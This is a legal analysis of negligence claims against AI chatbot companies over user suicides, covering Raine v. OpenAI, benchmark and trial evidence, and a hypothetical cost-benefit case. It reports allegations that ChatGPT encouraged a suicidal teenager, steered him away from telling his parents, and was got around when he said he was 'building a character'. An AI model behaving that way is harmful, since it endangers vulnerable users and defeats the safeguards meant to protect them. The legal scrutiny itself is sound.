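| Date | What OpenAI did | Adam Raine, died April 2025 | Mathias Habib, died April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Told its models to offer crisis resources and stay in the conversation | Before | Before |
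| February 2025 | Moved self-harm to the section of its rules on taking extra care | Before | Before |
| August 2025 | Published a weak result for GPT-4o in longer conversations and acknowledged the general problem | After | Before |
| September 2025 | Began sending some distressed users to its reasoning models | After | Before |
| October 2025 | Described training based on clinicians' advice | After | Before |

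The Habib family can use every row of the table to show what OpenAI knew or could do, and the exclusionary rules do not cover measures taken before the injury. The Raines have to prove knowledge from earlier material. One useful source is the February 2025 rules, which include a warning that the assistant "might cause harm by simply following user or developer instructions" and give self-harm instructions as an example. The public lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death, filed in October 2024, also came early enough. Neither proves that OpenAI knew its safeguards failed after hundreds of messages, so the Raines will want its internal test results from before April 2025.

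A company cannot plead ignorance of a problem if it avoided the test that would have revealed it. The Raines argue that OpenAI did something like this. According to their complaint, GPT-4o scored 100 percent on requests for self-harm instructions when OpenAI tested it with single messages. It scored 73.5 percent in the longer conversations described in OpenAI's August 2025 report on GPT-5. OpenAI could answer that the newer test was harder in other ways, and that a published report does not list every test the company ran. But OpenAI seems to have already had the technology to simulate a conversation of several messages in 2024. If its records show that it never tried, that would be strong evidence that it should have known more than it did.

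### Benchmarks and clinical trials

A benchmark score can compare two models on the same test or show that a company had noticed a weakness, but it cannot show that any particular conversation was safe. Suppose a model gives an acceptable reply 99 percent of the time, and a user in crisis receives 100 replies. If failures were independent, the chance of at least one bad reply would be about 63 percent. Real failures tend to cluster, so some users would see many bad replies and others none.

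Experts could test a conversation more directly by loading the exact version of ChatGPT that the person used, giving it the real messages up to a chosen point and generating the next reply several hundred times. They would then do the same with the proposed safeguard switched on. If the original model gave a dangerous reply in 40 percent of the runs and the version with the safeguard did so in 2 percent, jurors would have an estimate of how much the safeguard could reduce the risk at that point. Because the test requires the original model, the families should ask OpenAI early on to preserve retired models and their settings.

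OpenAI would challenge the experiment's method as well as its result. California still requires some new scientific techniques to be generally accepted in their field, and the company could argue that this stricter rule applies if another language model grades the replies. The experiment would be easier to defend if clinicians graded a sample of the replies without knowing which version wrote them.

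Clinical trials measure whether people who use a chatbot get better. The best-known trial tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College had been developing since 2019. Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau describe the trial in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*. They used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults who had depression or generalized anxiety disorder, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly gave 106 participants access to Therabot for four weeks, with daily prompts to use it, and put the rest on a waiting list.

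Symptoms fell by 51 percent on average among Therabot users with depression, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). The chatbot did not cause all of that improvement, since people on the waiting list improved too. On a depression scale from 0 to 27, scores fell by about 6 points in four weeks with Therabot and by about 2.6 points on the waiting list, which is still a substantial difference. But participants knew whether they had the chatbot, which may have affected how they rated their own symptoms, and a waiting list is easier to beat than treatment by a therapist.

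An AI company would cite the Therabot trial as evidence that conversations with software can help people, and that an overcautious safeguard could deprive them of that help. A family would reply that Therabot is very different from the product in their case. Its developers spent years on it, and staff monitored the trial's conversations and stepped in when they saw a safety problem or a bad answer. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) quotes the researchers' warning that companion chatbots "are not trained or evaluated" for treating clinical symptoms. Project leader Nicholas Jacobson draws a similar distinction in Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026), referring to AI that is "carefully built and carefully tested."

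The trial shows that close human supervision is possible for about a hundred users, but it is little evidence that the same is possible for hundreds of millions. It was also too small to show whether a chatbot prevents or causes suicides. If suicide affected one participant in 5,000 over the period, a trial of 210 people would probably record none, whatever effect the chatbot had.

Another trial is closer to ordinary use of ChatGPT. In March 2025, researchers from MIT and OpenAI reported on 981 people whom they had randomly assigned to different ways of talking to it for four weeks. People who used it more each day tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. Participants chose how much to use it, so the trial does not show that heavy use made them lonely. The trial's date may matter more than its result, because the findings gave OpenAI reason to look closely at its heaviest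 users weeks before Adam Raine died.

### Which evidence would count most

This ranking puts first the evidence that would most firmly establish a standard that courts could apply to the next defendant as well.

1. Records showing that several comparable companies were already using a specific safeguard before the harm, with their costs and error rates. These would show that the precaution was practical and that the defendant could have known about it.
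2. The defendant's own earlier tests showing that the safeguard worked on similar conversations, together with its reasons for not using it. This could be the most powerful proof of breach, but it might depend on one company's technology and finances.
3. An experiment on the exact model and conversation, explained by an engineer and a clinician who each stay within their expertise. Other companies could run the same experiment on their own chatbots.
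4. A written company rule that the chatbot repeatedly broke, with evidence that staff knew. The rule shows what the company thought workable, though it may have been aiming above the legal minimum.
5. Similar earlier incidents. They prove notice of a danger but do not identify the right precaution.
6. Technology that the company used for another purpose, such as blocking copyright requests. Its value depends on how similar the two tasks really are.
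7. General benchmark scores and clinical trials of other chatbots, which an expert would have to connect to the defendant's product.
8. Improvements that the defendant made after the harm. In a negligence claim, jurors may never hear about them, and if they do, a better safeguard in October does not prove that a careful company would have had it in April.

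## One safeguard tested from start to finish

A court that applied industry custom, the Hand formula and a safety statute to the same conversation might get a different answer from each. The hypothetical case below tests only one safeguard, human review of flagged conversations. Its figures are assumptions except where a source supports them.

### The hypothetical

Ben, a 34-year-old Californian, uses a general-purpose assistant for work emails and recipes. In October 2026 he tells it that he has been thinking about suicide, and he brings it up again on many evenings over the next six weeks. Each time, the assistant answers kindly and gives him the number of a crisis line. It never encourages suicide or tells him anything dangerous. The company's software flags his messages, but no employee reads them because the company has no staff for that work. In late November Ben dies by suicide.

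Ben's parents sue for negligence. They accept that nothing the assistant wrote made him worse, but they argue that a careful company would have sent the conversation to a trained person, who could have offered to connect him to a counselor or alerted someone close to him.

The Raines make a similar complaint, among many others. Watwe quotes their allegation that OpenAI could "flag messages for human review" and chose not to do so for conversations about self-harm. Ben's parents have a weaker case than the Raines because they allege only a failure to help, and after *Nally* a California judge might well find that the company owed Ben no duty of care. If the judge found a duty anyway, jurors would have to decide whether leaving out human review was a breach.

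### What the reviewers would cost

The company has a million weekly users. If OpenAI's estimate for ChatGPT also holds here, 0.15 percent of them, or 1,500 people, show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. Suppose the software detects 90 percent of these people and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users at risk | 1,350 | 150 | 1,500 |
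| Other users | 9,985 | 988,515 | 998,500 |
| All users | 11,335 | 988,665 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 12 percent of the flags are correct (1,350 of 11,335). If a reviewer earning $30 an hour spends ten minutes on each flagged conversation, each review costs $5 and all of them cost about $56,700 a week.

Under the Hand formula, jurors would compare that burden with the harm that review prevents. If the loss of a life counts as $13 million, which is close to the figures American federal agencies use to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost, then one death equals about 229 weekly bills. Review therefore pays for itself if it prevents at least one death in about 229 weeks, or nearly four and a half years.

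That target looks easy to meet. About 14 in every 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year, and at that rate about 620 of a million users would die by suicide in 229 weeks. Even if only one in ten of them had told the assistant about their suicidal thoughts, the software would have flagged about 55 of them, and reviewers would need to save only one.

The comparison stays the same for a larger company, because the costs and the deaths both grow with the number of users, but the practical burden is larger. With 700 million weekly users, the software would produce about 7.9 million flags a week. Reading them would take about 33,000 full-time reviewers and cost about $2.1 billion a year.

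### The costs that this leaves out

The burden includes users' loss of privacy as well as wages. The reviewer is a stranger who may read something the user has never told anyone, and on these figures almost nine in ten users whose conversations were reviewed were not at risk. eWeek's *OpenAI Sued By Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* pointed out that alerting real people to a user's behavior raises privacy issues. Suppose the average user would pay $20 to keep the reviewer from reading the conversation.

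Some reviewers will also call the police when they should not. If they do so for 1 percent of the people the software flagged by mistake, officers will make about 100 unnecessary visits a week. Suppose each visit costs $2,000, counting police time, fear and occasional injury.

| Costs that the jury counts | Weekly cost | Review pays if it prevents one death in |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' time | $56,700 | 229 weeks |
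| Reviewers' time and privacy | $283,400 | 46 weeks |
| Reviewers' time, privacy and police visits | $483,100 | 27 weeks |

Review might still pass this test, but the company can now seriously dispute that. The result also depends on the $20 and $2,000 figures, which nobody has measured.

The company's best argument is that some users would stop confiding in the assistant. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 21 percent of people said they had turned to AI partly because they feared what might happen if they told a professional. Asked how a chatbot should respond to someone thinking of suicide, 22 percent ranked an immediate connection to a human first and 25 percent ranked it last. But Kaveladze and colleagues cite a survey of people who had used a chatbot during a mental health crisis, most of whom wanted as much help as possible, including referrals elsewhere. These opinions about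 kinds of help do not show how many people would stop confiding in the assistant if they knew that an employee might read their messages.

Even a small effect of this kind could reverse the answer. Suppose that review saves one life every 20 weeks, a benefit worth $650,000 a week, which exceeds the full cost of $483,100. Now suppose that one user dies every 25 weeks because the prospect of review stopped them from talking. The net gain falls to one life every 100 weeks, worth $130,000 a week, which is far less than review costs.

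### A narrower safeguard

In a negligence case, the plaintiff chooses which missing precaution to complain about, so Ben's parents do not have to argue that the company should have reviewed every flag. A good lawyer would choose a cheap precaution that would have covered Ben, such as reviewing only people whom the software flagged in two consecutive weeks.

If the software's mistakes were independent from week to week, only about 100 users would be wrongly flagged twice. If the same 1,500 people remained at risk, the software would flag 1,215 of them (81 percent) both times, and about 92 percent of the reviews would concern someone at risk. The reviewers would cost about $6,600 a week. Even after adding the costs of privacy and police visits at the same rates, review would pay for itself if it prevented one death in about 373 weeks.

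In practice, mistakes would recur, because a novelist writing about suicide one week will probably still be writing about it the next. If half of the people wrongly flagged in the first week were flagged again in the second, only about 20 percent of the reviews would concern someone at risk. The rule would also be too slow for a person who was in danger on the first night. But Ben talked about suicide for six weeks, so neither problem gives the company much of a defense in his case.

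A company that copied OpenAI's opt-in trusted contacts and did not involve the police would avoid the cost of their visits and much of the loss of privacy.

Detection may not be an issue if someone told the company directly. Tech Observer describes a complaint that Paul Hebert, founder of the AI Recovery Collective, filed against OpenAI in May 2026. He alleges that the company did not respond to four suicide notifications sent in 2025. If those messages reached an employee, OpenAI could not use thousands of false alarms to justify any failure to respond.

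### Ben's case under each test

The choice of test matters as much as the arithmetic. The table assumes a duty of care and considers only breach.

| Test | How it applies | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary custom | Companies commonly refer users to crisis lines, but only OpenAI describes staff review before an alert | The jury decides, with custom favoring the company |
| Medical custom rule, using AI companies' practice | The company did what most of its competitors did | The company wins |
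| Medical custom rule, using clinicians' practice | A clinician would reassess a person who kept returning with suicidal thoughts | The family probably wins |
| Hand formula, reviewers' time only | Review needs to prevent one death in 229 weeks | The family probably wins |
| Hand formula, with the other assumed costs | Review needs to prevent one death in 27 weeks, after subtracting any deaths it causes | Uncertain |
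| California's SB 243 | The company had a crisis protocol and made referrals, and the law does not require human review | No negligence per se, but the ordinary negligence claim continues |

As evidence of custom, Ben's parents would cite OpenAI's reviewers to show that review is feasible. The company would reply that OpenAI's published system reviews an adult's case before alerting a contact the adult has chosen. If Ben would not have named a contact, adopting the same system might have made no difference to him.

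The medical custom rule gives opposite results depending on whose customs the court uses. If a company asked for the deference given to doctors, the family could dispute which doctors' customs should apply. A judge is unlikely to apply either version to a general-purpose assistant, so the realistic choice is between treating custom as evidence and using some rough form of the Hand comparison. On these facts, a jury could reasonably decide either way on whether failing to review every flag was a breach. It would have more reason to find a breach if the parents complained only that nobody looked even after weeks of repeated warnings.

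### Whether review would have saved Ben

Jurors who find a breach must still decide whether it caused the death. In California, they ask whether the company's carelessness was a substantial factor in the harm. Carelessness ordinarily doesn't count as a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it. The parents have to show that Ben would probably have lived if someone had reviewed his conversations.

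Several steps would have had to succeed for the safeguard to prevent Ben's death. Suppose the software was certain to flag him at some point in the six weeks, and a reviewer had an 80 percent chance of recognizing the danger. Suppose also that someone then had a 50 percent chance of reaching him in time and persuading him to accept help, and that the help had a 60 percent chance of preventing his death. Multiplying these three chances gives a 24 percent chance that the safeguard would have saved him. If the three were equal, each would have to be about 80 percent for the total to pass one half.

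So a jury could find that the company was careless and still have to reject the claim. If 100 people like Ben died without review, review would have saved about 24 of them, but no family could show that its own relative was probably among the 24. Under the Hand formula, a safeguard can be well worth its cost because the formula counts the risk to all users. But hardly any family can win damages for its absence, because each must prove that the safeguard would probably have saved its own relative.

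Some courts have relaxed the rule for patients. In *Herskovits v. Group Health* (1983), the Washington Supreme Court let a family sue over a late cancer diagnosis that had reduced a man's chance of survival from 39 to 25 percent. A California appeal court rejected a similar claim in *Bromme v. Pavitt* (1992), as did the House of Lords in *Gregg v Scott* (2005). Ben's parents would therefore need evidence that his chances were better than even.

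General evidence on whether contact works is mixed. In a San Francisco trial that Jerome Motto and Alan Bostrom published in 2001, former psychiatric patients who had refused further treatment were less likely to die by suicide in the first two years if staff sent them occasional short letters. Later trials of similar messages have been less consistent. The survey by Varadarajan and colleagues gives the company some support, because it found no detectable link between a chatbot suggesting professional or crisis help and people delaying action on suicidal urges. It also found that 71 percent of respondents were already in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both, so a reviewer who merely recommended treatment would often be recommending something the user already had.

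Evidence about Ben himself would matter more. His parents might show that he had accepted help in an earlier crisis, that his sister lived ten minutes away, or that he had asked the assistant whether anyone was reading. The company would point out that he never called the crisis line. His parents could answer that a call to his sister would not have required Ben to call anyone. They would therefore find causation easier to prove if the company had failed to alert a relative than if it had failed to offer counseling again.

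Calvert expects courts to decide causation case by case, because many factors influence suicide. Arnold & Porter advise defendants to raise existing mental illness, outside pressures and other people's conduct. They also say that a plaintiff must connect a specific feature of the system to a specific harm. Ben's parents have at least identified a specific feature. A family that complains a chatbot was too agreeable for months may have to separate the chatbot's influence from everything else in the person's life.

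### Suicide as an intervening act

Even if review would have saved Ben, the company can argue that he alone was legally responsible for his death. Courts traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that broke the causal chain between the defendant's carelessness and the death. In *Scheffer v. Railroad Company* (1881), a train collision injured Charles Scheffer, who became mentally disturbed and killed himself eight months later. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the railroad was not liable because his own act was the proximate cause of his death.

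Courts now recognize exceptions, including one for a defendant who caused the mental condition that led to the suicide. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeal court held that a negligent defendant could be liable if the injury left the person unable to control the suicidal impulse. If the person could still control it, the suicide broke the chain of causation and the negligent defendant was not liable. A defendant who had meant to cause serious distress could be liable even if the person had kept control, provided the distress was a substantial factor in the suicide.

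English law has moved further from *Scheffer*. A machine badly injured Thomas Corr at a car factory, and he became severely depressed and killed himself almost six years later. In *Corr v IBC Vehicles* (2008), the House of Lords held his employer liable for his death because the accident had caused the depression that led to it.

The other main exception applies where the defendant had a duty to protect the person from suicide. In *Reeves v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (1999), London police knew that a prisoner might try to kill himself, but they were careless and he killed himself in his cell. Although a doctor had found no mental illness, the House of Lords held the police liable, because a duty to guard against an act would mean little if the defendant could use that act as a defence. American courts have reasoned similarly about hospitals and jails.

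Ben's parents cannot use the exception in *Tate*, because they do not claim the assistant made him ill. They rely on the second exception, which depends on the judge's ruling about duty. If the judge held that the company had to take care to protect Ben from suicide, it would be odd to rule later that his suicide was legally unforeseeable. A judge who thinks an adult is responsible for his own death will probably rule earlier that the company had no duty.

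The families who accuse ChatGPT of deepening a crisis can use *Tate*, but they need difficult psychiatric evidence to show that the person could no longer control the impulse. They usually have to reconstruct the person's state of mind from messages. The company may cite calm, organized planning as evidence of control, but a psychiatrist could reply that a delusional person can still plan carefully.

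### Shared fault

Since *Li v. Yellow Cab* (1975), California plaintiffs who were partly at fault have been able to recover damages, reduced by their share of the blame. In a wrongful death case, the dead person's share reduces what the family receives. The family may also receive less if jurors blame other people, because each defendant pays only its own percentage of the damages for harms such as grief and lost companionship.

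Suppose Ben's parents prove $200,000 in financial losses and $3 million in other losses. Jurors put 50 percent of the blame on the company, 30 percent on Ben and 20 percent on a clinic that had cancelled his appointments. The company owes 70 percent of the financial losses, because a court can make it cover the clinic's share, and 50 percent of the other losses. The total is $1.64 million, about half of what the parents lost.

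It is hard to say whether jurors should blame a suicidal person at all. In *Reeves* the Lords halved the damages because the prisoner had been of sound mind. In *Cowan v. Doering* (1988), however, the New Jersey Supreme Court refused to let a hospital blame a suicidal patient for the kind of act it had a duty to prevent. The approach in *Cowan* is more convincing when the defendant knew why the person might not look after himself. Ben's repeated messages gave the company that information, at least in the sense that its software received them. But an assistant has no control over an adult in his own home, and a court might decide that Ben kept some responsibility that a patient on a locked ward does not have.

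### OpenAI's answer in *Raine*

OpenAI raised most of these arguments in its answer in *Raine*, filed on November 25, 2025. It denied causing Adam's death, pointing to his earlier risk factors and ChatGPT's many referrals to help. According to *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, the company attributed the harm to his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. It also blamed his "failure to heed warnings" and other people's failure to respond to obvious distress. It defended GPT-4o's testing and invoked Section 230.

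The evidence of earlier risk is relevant, but it does not settle causation. A defendant is generally liable for making a vulnerable person worse, even if a stronger person would not have been harmed. OpenAI says Adam told ChatGPT that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. If that is true, the company can argue that the danger came from his existing condition, and his parents can ask what changed in the last months.

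According to Carrier Management (2025), OpenAI says Adam told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly reached out to people in the weeks and days before his death and been ignored. If jurors believe this, they may doubt that an alert would have saved him, and they could assign some of the blame to those people. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replies that ChatGPT steered Adam away from telling his parents about his suicidal thoughts. If that is true, OpenAI could hardly blame his parents for failing to act on thoughts its own product had encouraged him to hide. An alert might also have made them aware of those thoughts.

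The terms of use are a weaker defense. They required users under 18 to have a parent's consent, and prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. OpenAI also relies on a clause under which people use ChatGPT at their "sole risk" and agree not to treat its output as their only source of truth. In California, a minor can usually cancel a contract, and jurors compare a teenager's care with that of others the same age. The part of the clause about truth has little to do with a complaint that ChatGPT encouraged a suicidal boy.

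Misuse would help OpenAI defend against the product claims mainly if the company could not have foreseen it. The Raines say that Adam easily got past the warnings by giving harmless reasons for his questions, such as "building a character." They also allege that OpenAI's rules required the model to assume good intentions and barred it from asking users to clarify what they meant. If so, OpenAI would struggle to call this use unforeseeable. It could better argue that no chatbot can detect every false explanation, and that Adam's efforts to get around the safeguards show they had some effect.

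Edelson accused OpenAI of ignoring the family's main allegations, including that it rushed GPT-4o to market, that it changed its rules to keep the model talking about self-harm, and that ChatGPT encouraged Adam in his last hours. These allegations separate *Raine* from Ben's case. If the Raines prove them, they will not have to rely only on what a human reviewer might have done. They can also argue that Adam would have lived if ChatGPT had not written certain things to him, but they would have to prove that too.

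OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says the complaint quoted selected parts of Adam's chats that needed more context. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal, and in December 2025 it said the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed. Jurors would need to read far more than the referrals, because counting the times ChatGPT suggested help would not show them what it wrote in between.
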